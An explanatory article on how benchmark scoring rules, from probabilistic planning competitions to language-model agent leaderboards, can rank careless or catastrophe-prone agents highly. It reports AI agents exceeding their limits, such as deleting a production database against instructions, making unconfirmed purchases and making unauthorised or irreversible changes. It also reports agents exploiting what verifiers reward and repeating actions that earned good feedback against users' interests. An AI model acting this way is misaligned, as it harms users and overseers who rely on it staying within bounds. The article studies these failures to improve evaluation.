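# How benchmark scoring rules shape whether agents learn to avoid catastrophic outcomes

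## Agents, scores and catastrophes: the background

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment. Examples include a planner that steers a simulated delivery truck and a language model that can run commands on somebody's computer. Researchers use benchmarks to compare agents. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which turns an agent's results into a number, usually the share of tasks it completes.

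An agent may be able to top a benchmark while causing more disasters than its rivals, and other agents may then learn to do the same because of the score. Whether the first can happen is mostly a matter of arithmetic. The second depends on what people do with the score, and the evidence on that is much patchier.

### The basic terms

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) gives an example that illustrates most of the vocabulary. Someone has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day of the show. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time, but at a very high price. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the route has a layover, and they will miss the concert if they miss the connection.

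The figures in this example are invented. Being at the concert is worth $1,000 to the traveller. The airline charges $200 and gets them there 80% of the time. The jet costs $900 and gets them there 99% of the time.

The traveller is the agent, though a program could face the same choice. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action in each situation, such as "take the airline, and go home if the connection fails". A run is one attempt from start to finish, and the reward is the number it earns. An airline run earns $800 if the connection holds and loses $200 if it doesn't. The expected reward is the average over endlessly many runs, which is 0.8 × 800 − 0.2 × 200 = $600 for the airline and 0.99 × 1,000 − 900 = $90 for the jet. The success rate is the share of runs that reach the goal, which is 80% for the airline and 99% for the jet. Scoring by success rate instead of expected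 reward therefore reverses the ranking of the same two policies.

A dead end is a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, such as a missed connection. A catastrophe is an outcome that nobody can undo, or that does far more harm than failing the task. If the traveller drives ten hours on no sleep and crashes, that is a catastrophe. A missed connection is not, because the traveller loses only an evening and some money. The benchmark's designers have to define what counts as a catastrophe before testing. The catastrophe rate is the share of runs in which one occurs, whether or not the agent reaches the goal. A run in which the driver cripples a cyclist and still makes the concert therefore counts as both a success and a catastrophe.

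Researchers usually write such problems down as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (at home, at the layover, at the venue), the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. For an agent that starts in state $s_0$ and follows policy $\pi$, the expected reward is

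$$J^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} R(S_t, A_t)\right]$$

where $S_t$ and $A_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and $R$ is the reward for that step. The sum adds up a single run. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the runs that chance could produce, each weighted by its probability. Kolobov and colleagues write the same thing with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. Testers can't observe endlessly many runs, so they estimate the average from however many they can afford.

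Anything this kind of score registers about a run has to come in through $R$. If $R$ gives an unfinished report and a wiped database the same value, then more runs won't help. Take two invented agents, each of which makes 100 attempts at tidying up a company's customer records:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached, no damage | 90 | 88 |
| Goal reached, but backups destroyed | 0 | 2 |
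| Harmless failure | 10 | 6 |
| Failure, and backups destroyed | 0 | 4 |
| **Success rate** | **90%** | **90%** |
| **Catastrophe rate** | **0%** | **6%** |

A success rate is an average reward in which reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Agent B's ten failures therefore each score 0, although four of them destroyed the backups. Two other runs destroyed the backups on the way to the goal, and each scores 1. If agent B finished one more task, it would lead the table, 91% to 90%.

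Penalizing catastrophes helps separate safe agents from dangerous ones, but not in every case. With a penalty of 10 for each catastrophe, agent A scores 0.90 and agent B scores (90 − 60)/100 = 0.30. But an agent that never harms anything and completes only 30 tasks in 100 also scores 0.30, so the average alone doesn't distinguish a safe agent that completes few tasks from a dangerous one that completes many.

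Deployed agents have already produced failures of this kind. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite both cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where they object that the usual mean success rate counts formatting errors and deleted files alike.

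Controlled tests also find damage in successful runs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office-style tasks. The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2%. They did both in 11.4% of runs, and a check of the final result alone would count those as successes. However, most of these runs came from tasks with ambiguous instructions. On the 156 tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is probably the fairer figure. An unauthorised change also need not be a catastrophe. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) is more worrying on severity, because its audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. Many came late in long runs, when the agent deleted files or freed up resources to keep going.

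When Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on a simulated customer-service desk, the most capable model from each provider broke the rules least often. This is evidence against the view that better scores go with more damage, but it rests on 26 tasks and on a language model's judgement of the transcripts. The test can therefore show a trend in ordinary violations, but hardly anything about a disaster that happens once in several thousand runs.

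### From score to behaviour

A score changes behaviour only when people act on it. They can do so by selection, by tuning or by training.

Selection means that somebody looks at the ranking and deploys or copies the winner. This changes the mix of agents in use without changing any individual agent. If the score ignores catastrophes, selection neither favours nor penalises them directly, so the catastrophe rate among deployed agents rises only if higher-scoring candidates also cause more catastrophes. That could happen where, for example, skipping a confirmation step saves time and lets an agent finish more tasks.

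It is not entirely clear how strongly people select by score. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about language-model leaderboards. Five had barely heard of them. Seven said they chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues, and those who did use the rankings distrusted them and treated them as a rough guide. The participants were academics recruited through one university department and their acquaintances, so the interviews don't show how companies that buy agents choose them. The colleagues' advice may also have been based on a leaderboard.

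Developers also select among their own models before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers. It found that the Arena let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best scorer. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Because the Arena measures user preferences and not the harm agents cause, this is evidence of how strongly developers select, but not of how that selection affects the catastrophe rate.

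The second route is tuning, in which developers change the prompt, the tools, the memory or the training data and keep whatever raises the score. The gains can be large. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

An optimiser can do the same job without a person. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an optimiser rewrote an agent's harness (the software and standing instructions around the model) over four rounds, using three tasks. It settled on three rules. The agent should identify what the verifier (the program that checks the work) actually rewards, try a larger change when the score stalls, and protect its best version from a bad late edit. The last rule is a sort of caution, but it protects only the score. The gains carried over to similar tasks and to another model, but not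 to unrelated kinds of task.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) warns that tuning an agent for success could make it less safe. A new description of the agent's tools might save computation but weaken the limits on what the agent may do, and a new verifier might raise the pass rate by accepting sloppy solutions. These are possibilities rather than measured results.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested a coding agent that worked through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its own attempts. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, did not change. With the strategies in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. But the test measured refusals rather than accidents, and it compared an agent with notes to an agent without any.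 The result therefore doesn't show whether pursuing a higher score caused the drop or whether any prompt full of coding advice would have had the same effect.

In a second, more relevant experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models hand-written records of past cases, with the feedback each action had earned, and then a new request. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback even though it now worked against the user or the business. One illustration is a service agent that offers refunds nobody asked for because it has seen refunds please customers.

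The third route is training, where the score becomes the reward. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe how this works for language models. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm updates the weights to make the more successful strategies more likely. Developers can use the same tasks and graders for benchmarking and for training. One employee of a company that builds these tasks and graders estimated that requests for training are perhaps ten to twenty times as common as requests for benchmarks. So a scoring rule written to compare agents may well end up shaping how they behave.

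Some of these algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing when every attempt gets the same score. Suppose two attempts fail, and one of them also deletes a customer's files. If both score zero, training doesn't discourage the attempt that deleted the files any more than the other. If reckless attempts reach the goal more often, training can encourage them. Experiments would have to show whether trained agents become more reckless in this way.

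Selection, tuning and training each need their own evidence because they work differently. Selection leaves every agent as it was, tuning often changes only what surrounds the model, and training changes the model itself. The eight interviews are evidence about whether people choose agents by leaderboard, not about what a model learns from a reward. The fall in refusals came from notes in a prompt, so it doesn't by itself show that updating the weights on the same benchmark would have a similar effect. An experiment in which training produced a reckless agent wouldn't show that companies deploy reckless leaderboard winners.

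### The planning competition

Some of the most useful evidence on scoring rules is older than language-model agents. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the competition has run every two or three years since 1998. Researchers enter planners, which are programs that read a formal description of a problem and work out what to do. The probabilistic track, in which actions have uncertain results, first ran in 2004, and the competition's *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track* page lists further editions in 2006, 2008, 2011, 2014, 2018 and 2023. *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) reports that ten planners competed on twenty problems in the first edition. The organisers averaged each planner's results over repeated runs, and a planner that ignored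 chance altogether won overall.

The competition is instructive because its organisers write the probabilities themselves, so researchers can sometimes compute the best policy under a given scoring rule. One of the 2004 problems was a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in which a planner moves five disks from peg to peg, one or two at a time, and may drop a disk and lose it forever, which is a dead end. Moving one disk at a time is safer until the biggest disk has moved, and moving two at a time is safer afterwards. Younes and colleagues calculate that a planner which switches at that point succeeds with probability 0.62, compared with 0.39 for one that always moves single disks. Nobody can do this calculation for a language model operating freely on a company's servers, because the probabilities are unknown.

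The planning problems are also simpler than real life in how they treat failure. In the 2004 puzzle, losing a disk is scored no worse than any other failure, so the puzzle is about dead ends but not catastrophes in the full sense. Even in these problems, the best policy is often impractical to compute because the number of states grows so quickly with problem size. In 2023 the organisers set the top of the scale at the best result that any entrant or baseline planner had achieved, not at a computed optimum. *An Analysis of the Probabilistic Track of the IPC 2018* (Geißer, Speck and Keller, 2019) demonstrated flaws in the scoring rule that decided the 2018 track.

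## Working out which behaviour a scoring rule prefers

A scoring rule prefers one policy to another if it gives that policy the higher expected score. The preferred policy can often be worked out by hand, before any agent has run. The procedure is to write down a few candidate policies, including a reckless one, a safe but inefficient one, and one that does nothing, then list the possible outcomes of each with their probabilities and compute its expected score.

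The last step is to find the break-even penalty, which is the penalty per catastrophe at which two policies receive equal scores. If the policies score $S_1$ and $S_2$ without any penalty, and their catastrophe rates are $c_1$ and $c_2$, it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{c_1 - c_2}$$

Of the two agents that tidied up customer records, agent B finished one task ahead, at 91% to agent A's 90%. Agent B's catastrophe rate is 6% and agent A's is 0%, so the break-even penalty is 0.01/0.06, or about 0.17. Agent A scores higher under any rule that subtracts more than a sixth of a task each time an agent destroys the backups. If the safer policy already has the higher score, the formula gives a negative number and no penalty is needed.

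### The rule of 2004

Younes and colleagues, who organised the 2004 planning competition, had to trade off reaching the goal against the cost of getting there. They scored each run as the goal reward, if the planner reached the goal, minus the cost of its actions. A planner had 15 minutes to complete 30 runs of a problem. Runs it didn't finish scored 0, and its score for the problem was the average over all 30. Some problems had no action costs, so only the share of successful runs mattered for them.

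A planner could also send a "done" action in any state, which ended the run without a penalty. This served a mathematical purpose by ensuring that every state had at least one choice that lost no more points. Without it, a planner in a hopeless position might have kept losing points for as long as it acted, because other actions carried a penalty. But the rule also gave no penalty for the state in which a planner stopped, however bad that state was.

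### Three ways to drive across Tireworld

In Tireworld, one of the competition's problems, a car has to cross a map. In the version with costs, reaching the destination earns 100 points. Each move deducts 1 point and gives the car a flat tyre with probability 0.15, and a car with a flat can't move. Some places on the map have spare tyres. The car can carry one spare at a time, and loading or fitting it deducts 1 point. A driver with a flat and no spare can call for a repair, which deducts 100 points, or send "done" and leave the car where it is.

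The reckless policy is to take the direct route, which is nine moves long and passes no spares, and to give up after a flat. Younes and colleagues put its chance of success at $0.85^9$, or about 0.23, which is the chance of making nine moves without a flat. But a car that gets a flat as it pulls into the destination has still arrived. Only the first eight moves have to go well, so the chance of arriving is really $0.85^8$, or about 0.27. The paper's own reward figures agree with the second number, as the calculation shows. The car always makes the first move, makes the second with probability 0.85, the third with probability $0.85^2$, and so on. The expected reward is therefore

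$$100 \times 0.85^8 - (1 + 0.85 + 0.85^2 + \dots + 0.85^8) \approx 27.2 - 5.1 = 22.1$$

Younes and colleagues give "just over 22". With 0.23 in place of 0.27, the result would have been about 18.

The safe but costly policy is to take the same route and pay for a repair after every flat. The car then always arrives and always makes nine moves. It can expect 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 flats on the way, again leaving out a flat on arrival, so the expected reward is

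$$100 - 9 - 1.2 \times 100 = -29$$

Under the third policy, the driver takes a longer, careful route to collect spares and gives up if the car has a flat and there is no spare to fit. The first spare is three moves away, and the car reaches it without a flat with probability $0.85^3$, about 0.61. Three stretches of four moves each follow. The car carries one spare, so it can survive one flat per stretch and has a 0.89 chance of completing each one. The last two moves are certain to succeed. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.43, but that is too low, because a flat on arrival at a place with a spare does no harm and the car can sometimes skip a detour. Younes and colleagues correct for both and get a success rate of just over 0.57 and an expected reward of just under 45.

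The table adds a fourth policy, sending "done" at once and staying at home. It also shows what happens if the rule penalises every run that ends with the car stranded, meaning stuck on the road with a flat tyre.

| Policy | Reaches the goal | Ends stranded | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 100 | Score, penalty 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route, give up after a flat | 27% | 73% | 22 | −51 | −123 |
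| Careful route with spares | 57% | 43% | 45 | 2 | −41 |
| Direct route, pay for repairs | 100% | 0% | −29 | −29 | −29 |
| Stay at home | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the 2004 rule, a driver who takes the direct route and abandons the car nearly three times in four scores 51 points more than one who pays for repairs and always arrives. A penalty of 51/0.73, or about 70, for each abandoned car would make their scores equal. The careful route and paid repairs break even at a penalty of 74/0.43, or about 170. Below 70, the three travelling policies rank careful, direct, paid. Between 70 and 170, paid repairs rank second, and above 170 they rank first. The careful route beats the direct one even without a penalty, since it earns more and strands fewer cars.

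Staying at home scores better than the direct route once the penalty exceeds about 30, and better than the careful route once it exceeds about 105. If a designer set the penalty at 200 to reward drivers who always arrive, staying at home would score highest of the four policies. The designer could instead apply the penalty to every run that ends short of the destination. Staying at home would then score −200, and paid repairs would score highest at penalties above about 170. But this rule would treat a car in its garage and a car stuck in the wilderness as equally bad, so it would no longer distinguish a harmless failure from a catastrophe.

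Some less obvious policies beat all the obvious ones. At a stranding penalty of 70, the direct route scores about −29 whether the driver gives up after every flat or pays for every repair. A driver who pays if five or fewer moves remain, and gives up otherwise, scores about −18. A flat one move from the goal is worth repairing once the penalty exceeds 1, because the repair and the last move take 101 off the score and reaching the goal adds 100. Each additional move from the goal raises that threshold by 16, 1 for the move and 15 for the extra risk of having to pay for another repair, so with eight moves to go it is 113. As the penalty rises, a driver set on the direct route should therefore pay for repairs at more points along it, and there is no single penalty at which the right behaviour switches from reckless to safe.

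Kolobov and colleagues build this kind of choice into their theory of planning with dead ends. In one version, the agent takes a fixed penalty $D$ and stops wherever the expected cost of reaching the goal is $D$ or more. The penalty is in effect the value placed on reaching the goal. Comparing a few named policies is still useful, because a rule that ranks a bad policy first has a problem. But a rule can rank them reasonably and still give its highest score to a bad policy outside the comparison.

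### What the planners did

The competition's results closely matched the arithmetic. In the version of Tireworld with costs, NMRDPP, FF-rePlan and mGPT reached the destination in all 30 runs, according to *Engineering a Conformant Probabilistic Planner* (Onder, Whelan and Li, 2006). Probapop, which Onder and colleagues built, reached it in 6. Yet according to Younes and colleagues, Probapop was the only entrant with a positive score, except possibly for one whose results a server bug had spoiled. The planners that always arrived did so by paying for repairs, which left them with scores below zero.

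Probapop won this problem without being able to detect a flat tyre and give up. It was a "blind" planner, which commits to a fixed sequence of actions and can't observe their results. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, list its average reward as 11. That matches 6 arrivals in 30 runs, which would average 20 points per run, minus nine points for nine moves. Probapop therefore apparently kept making moves, and losing points for them, after the tyre had gone flat.

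Poor planning alone does not explain why some planners paid for repairs. In the version of Tireworld without a repair service, mGPT reached the goal in 16 of 30 runs, about as often as the best possible policy would, while FF-rePlan reached it in 7. mGPT could evidently find its way around the map. *mGPT* (Bonet and Geffner, 2005) explains that the planner handles only tasks in which it must reach the goal with certainty, at the lowest expected cost, so it paid for repairs when they were available.

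The organisers also ranked the planners on the same problems solely by how often they reached the goal, ignoring action costs. The planner that reached it in all 30 attempts earned full marks, while Probapop, which reached it in 6, earned a fifth of that. The two rankings therefore put different planners ahead at Tireworld.

### Counting negative scores as zero

In the overall ranking, Younes and colleagues counted a negative score on any problem as zero, because planners that had not attempted a problem would otherwise have had an advantage over planners that tried it and lost points. This makes sense for a competition meant to encourage attempts at hard problems, but it fits poorly with the scoring rule. In Tireworld, a planner can stay at home and score 0, which the rule rates above paying for repairs. A planner that deliberately does this gets the same score as one that never attempted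 the problem.

The zero floor would also have limited the effect of any penalty for being stranded. With the floor in place, paid repairs score 0 instead of −29. As the penalty rises, the careful route's expected score falls from 45, reaches 0 at a penalty of about 105, and falls no further. Paid repairs can therefore match the careful route's score but never exceed it, even at a penalty of a million. More generally, once a policy's score has reached the floor, further catastrophes don't lower it.

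A floor of zero can also reward risk. In an invented example, a planner's average over its 30 runs is equally likely to be +40 or −40, so its expected score is 0. If negative scores count as zero, it gets 40 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is 20. A planner that always averages +10 has the higher expected score under the original rule but the lower one with the floor. Organisers can avoid both problems by keeping negative scores and handling absent planners separately, for instance by giving them the score of a poor but serious baseline policy.

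### Was the rule wrong?

There is a good defence of the 2004 rule. A repair subtracts 100 points and reaching the goal adds 100, so a driver with a flat and no spare who carries on will lose at least the points deducted for the remaining moves. Giving up is the right choice under this scoring, and a planner that chooses the repair anyway is failing at its task. The winning behaviour isn't reckless just because the car doesn't arrive.

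I find nothing to fault in that reasoning, so the fault, if there is one, has to lie in the costs.

The rule gives no penalty for being stranded. That may be about right if the driver can walk home from wherever the car stops, but it is badly wrong if the road crosses a desert, and better planning can't make up for it. The organisers were testing planners and had no particular setting in mind, so it would be unfair to blame them for this. But if a designer never considers how heavily to penalise an outcome, the effect is the same as setting its penalty to zero.

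The number of points deducted for a repair matters just as much as the penalty for being stranded. Even with no such penalty, repairing would beat giving up on the direct route if a repair deducted less than about 57 points, and it would also beat the careful route if the deduction were below about 38. Anyone who checks a rule this way should therefore vary every made-up number, not only the penalty.

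### The same test on self-driving cars

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied much the same procedure to published reward functions, the formulas researchers use to train driving programs. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten papers they studied most closely gave enough detail for the calculation, and in seven of those nine, the car that crashed scored higher than the parked car.

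For a finer test, they added a drive that succeeds and turned the break-even question round. Instead of asking what penalty would make two policies equal, they kept the penalty as it was and asked how likely success must be before driving scores as well as staying parked. That probability $p$ solves

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

where $G$ is the total reward for a drive. In Tireworld without a stranding penalty, staying at home scores 0, a successful direct trip scores 91, and a trip that ends in a flat costs about 4 points in moves. This gives a $p$ of about 4%. The 2004 rule would favour setting out even if the car arrived only once in 25 attempts.

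Knox and colleagues converted their results into kilometres per collision. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have rated a car acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. The estimate for the teenager is rough, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

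One objection is that a heavy crash penalty may teach a program to stay parked early in training, when it can't yet drive well enough for driving to be worth the risk. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a light penalty and raise it to its true value as the program improves.

### Dummy policies for language-model agents

Even when the probabilities are unknown, a designer can run dummy policies with almost no effort. These are trivial programs whose behaviour is known in advance. If one that does nothing useful scores well, there is a flaw in the tasks or the scoring rule.

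Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. The empty agent passed such tasks without looking up a booking or reading a rule, because changing nothing was enough to pass.

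Doing nothing should sometimes earn points. Leaving a non-refundable ticket alone is the right outcome, and an agent that wrongly changes it deserves a lower score. But the score for leaving it alone is the same whether the agent understood the rules or never answered. Crediting inaction also makes 38% the practical zero of the scale, which readers can't tell from the leaderboard alone.

The *Benchmark* page of Princeton University's HAL agent leaderboard describes a cleaned version that keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. The removed tasks had wrong answer keys, ambiguous instructions or answers that contradicted the airline's policy. These faults differ from the one the empty agent exposed, so anyone using the cleaned version should run the empty agent on it again.

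A do-nothing program tests only whether a scoring rule rewards inaction. To test whether the rule also gives high scores to agents that cause damage, a designer needs a program that does something harmful. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include an automatic solver, a program that completes each task correctly, to prove that the tasks are possible. The designer can add a destructive step to the end of that solver and run it in a sealed test environment. On the customer-records task, the modified solver would tidy up every record and then delete the backups. A scoring rule based only on the state of the records would give it 100%.

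## Choosing tasks that separate careful agents from careless ones

A penalty for catastrophes lowers an agent's score only on tasks where a catastrophe can happen. If a benchmark has few such tasks, a careless agent can get the highest score even when the scoring formula is sensible.

Suppose a benchmark adds 1 point for each finished task and subtracts 10 for each catastrophe. A careless agent finishes 95% of its tasks. A careful agent, which spends some of its time checking, finishes 90%. Where there is something to destroy, the careless agent destroys it in one run out of ten and the careful agent never does. If 3% of the tasks are hazardous in this way, the careless agent averages 0.95 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.92 points per run and beats the careful agent's 0.90. If 20% are hazardous, it averages 0.75 and loses. The two agents break even when the share of hazardous tasks is

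$$h^* = \frac{S_1 - S_2}{\lambda\,(c_1 - c_2)}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the success rates, $\lambda$ is the penalty, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the catastrophe rates on the hazardous tasks alone. In this invented example $h^*$ is 0.05/(10 × 0.1), or 5%. Halving the share of hazardous tasks changes the ranking in the same way as halving the penalty, so a designer who sets the penalty with care and then takes whatever tasks are to hand has left half the job to luck.

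### How FF-Replan works

This happened in the 2004 planning competition, which FF-Replan won while ignoring chance. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe how the program works in *FF-Replan* and openly call it a strawman.

FF-Replan first rewrites the problem so that each action has only one possible result. It then uses FF, a fast planner for problems that involve no chance, to find a list of actions that leads to the goal. FF-Replan carries out these actions one at a time and checks whether each new state matches the plan. If a state doesn't match, it calls FF again from that state. It repeats this process until it reaches the goal or runs out of time.

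The two versions differ in how they rewrite the problem. For example, a block might explode three times in ten when a robot arm puts it down. The single-outcome version, which competed in 2004, keeps only the most likely result of each action, so in its model putting a block down is always safe. The all-outcomes version turns every possible result into a separate action. FF can then choose between "put the block down and nothing happens" and "put the block down and it explodes", as if it could control the result. This model includes explosions, but a plan never has to include one unless it helps.

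Neither version deliberately avoids dead ends. If a route with a 40% chance of leading to a dead end is shorter than a safe one, both versions will usually take it. The all-outcomes version takes an action only if some plan starting with that action has a nonzero chance of reaching the goal, so it never chooses certain failure, and it stops acting once it is in a dead end. But it treats a one-in-a-million chance of success the same as a near-certainty.

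### The problems of 2004

Fourteen of the 20 problems in 2004 were variants of Blocksworld or Boxworld. In Blocksworld the planner stacks blocks in a given pattern, and a block slips onto the table a quarter of the time. In Boxworld it delivers boxes by truck and plane, and a truck ends up in the wrong city one time in five. Neither has any dead ends. A planner that drops a block can pick it up again, and in the versions that penalize actions, picking it up takes 1 point off a reward of 500.

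FF-Replan won overall, with mGPT second. Because Blocksworld and Boxworld dominated the set, the organisers also ranked the planners on the other six problems alone, where FF-Replan did much worse. The table shows how often four planners reached the goal, according to Yoon and colleagues, who ran the all-outcomes version after the competition.

| Problem | Dead ends | FF-Replan, single-outcome | FF-Replan, all-outcomes | mGPT | NMRDPP |
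|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld and Boxworld (14 problems, 420 runs) | No | 360 | 420 | 150 | 30 |
| Exploding Blocksworld (30 runs) | Yes | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tireworld without repairs (30 runs) | Yes | 7 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Towers of Hanoi (30 runs) | Yes | 0 | 11 | 0 | 15 |
| Tireworld with repairs (30 runs) | No | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Fileworld (30 runs) | No | 14 | 29 | 30 | 3 |
| Zeno Travel (30 runs) | No | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

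On the fourteen Blocksworld and Boxworld problems, the version of FF-Replan that competed reached the goal in 86% of runs and mGPT in 36%. On the other six problems, FF-Replan reached it in 30% and mGPT in 59%. At those rates, mGPT would have had the higher overall success rate if the other kinds of problem had made up more than about 63% of the set instead of 30%. A different choice of problems could therefore have changed the winner by success rate under the same scoring rule.

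Not all of FF-Replan's trouble comes from carelessness, though. Only three of the six problems have dead ends. In Zeno Travel, which has none, each attempt to board a plane has a 1 in 20 chance of success, and the planner only has to keep trying. The single-outcome version models only the most likely result of each action. For boarding, that result is that nothing happens, so in its model nobody can ever board, and it failed all 30 runs. The all-outcomes version takes no more account of probabilities, but it succeeded in all 30.

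On the three problems with dead ends, the FF-Replan that competed reached the goal in 10 of 90 runs, while the best possible policies would have averaged about 50. NMRDPP, which takes probabilities into account, reached it in 24, and the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan reached it in 23. So only three of the 20 problems tested whether a planner avoids dead ends, and even on those, a planner that weighed the risks did hardly better than one that ignored them.

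Younes and colleagues similarly concluded that adding random failures to an ordinary planning problem is not enough to make it interesting, because simple replanning can handle them.

### Exploding blocks

Exploding Blocksworld was one of the problems the organisers designed to catch a replanner out. The usual way to solve Blocksworld is to spread all the blocks out on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up. In this version every block starts out armed. Each time the planner puts an armed block down, the block explodes with probability 0.3 and destroys whatever is underneath. After seven armed blocks have gone onto the table, the chance that the table is gone is

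$$1 - 0.7^7 \approx 0.92$$

and without a table the planner can't finish.

A block can explode only once, so a careful planner disarms it first by repeatedly putting it on a spare block, one that the goal doesn't require, until it explodes. In the competition's problem, four of the eleven blocks were spare, but two of the spares lay underneath other blocks. The best plan disarms two blocks on the two free spares and builds the first tower with them. No safe moves are left after that, so the planner has to put an armed block onto one it needs, which frees another spare, and it has to take the same risk once more at the end. Each risky move has a 0.7 chance of success, so the plan's chance of success is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

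A task can separate careful agents from careless ones only if some careful agent is good enough to do it. This problem is otherwise well designed for the purpose, because the obvious method is careless and likely to end in catastrophe, while a careful planner can avoid much of the risk. But the only entrant to succeed was FF-Replan, a careless planner, which did so in 3 of 30 runs. The others failed or did not attempt the problem.

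### More dead ends in 2006

The second competition had nine domains, or families of problems, with 15 problems in each. Bonet and Givan (2006) report in *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* that each planner had 30 runs at each problem, for a total of 4,050, and that a planner called FPG won by reaching the goal in 54% of them. FF-Replan was not an official entrant, and Givan, who had helped to build it, was one of the organisers. When Yoon and colleagues ran FF-Replan's all-outcomes version on the same problems, it reached the goal in about 77% of runs and beat FPG in eight of the nine domains.

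This is more awkward than the 2004 result because dead ends, which had been rare, were now in five of the nine domains. FF-Replan had the highest success rate in three of those five and the second highest in the other two.

Tireworld was one of the five, and FF-Replan succeeded there in 82% of runs, although it never looks for spare tyres as a precaution. Yoon and colleagues found that many of the maps didn't require a careful choice of route. On the maps that did, FF-Replan seemed to have succeeded because it happened not to get a flat. Its successful trips averaged only 2.7 actions, so it had few chances to get one. Another entrant, FOALP, averaged 5.1 actions per successful trip and succeeded about as often. That fits the idea that detours gained little, though the two averages may cover different maps.

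Exploding Blocksworld had also become easier. Losing the table no longer immediately ended a planner's chances, and Yoon and colleagues found that planning for explosions mattered much less than in 2004. FF-Replan succeeded in 52% of runs, compared with 17% for the same version on the 2004 problem. Looking ahead still improved its results significantly in a prototype they built, which simulated each available action several times before choosing one and used FF-Replan to select the later actions in each simulation.

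Yoon and colleagues think that FF-Replan did well in domains with dead ends mainly because it could handle larger problems than its rivals. Success rate counts running out of time and reaching a dead end equally as failures, so a fast, careless planner can outscore a slow, careful one. That may be the right result if the benchmark is meant to measure speed, but it makes a high score in a domain full of dead ends weak evidence of caution.

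### When ignoring chance matters

By 2007 planning researchers were openly discussing whether their problem sets adequately represented the technical challenges and whether a single objective function was enough to compare planners. Both questions were on the programme of a workshop at ICAPS, their main conference (*W6. International Planning Competition*, 2007).

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, offered a definition of the problems that a competition ought to include. They called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if a planner that removes chance from it loses crucial information and does worse as a result. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) puts their conditions in plain language:

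- There is more than one way to reach the goal.
- The agent's own choices, and not only luck, affect which way it goes.
- At some point on the way, the agent can choose between two actions that might both still reach the goal, and one of them is more likely to lead to a dead end.

Ordinary Blocksworld fails the last condition because it has no dead ends. A problem also fails if its dead ends are unavoidable or too easy to avoid. Any planner searching for the goal, including FF-Replan, will avoid an action that can lead only to a dead end, so the dangerous action must also be a possible way to reach the goal.

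Little and Thiébaux's example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The single-outcome version of FF-Replan keeps only the 60% outcome, in which the climber gets down safely, so it chooses to climb down. The all-outcomes version can choose which outcome to plan for, and it chooses the same one. A further variant gives each outcome a cost of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is its probability. Climbing down unaided then costs $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$ and calling for help costs $-\ln 1 = 0$, so this variant calls for help. That is the right choice here, but on many other problems the variant still falls short of the best plan.

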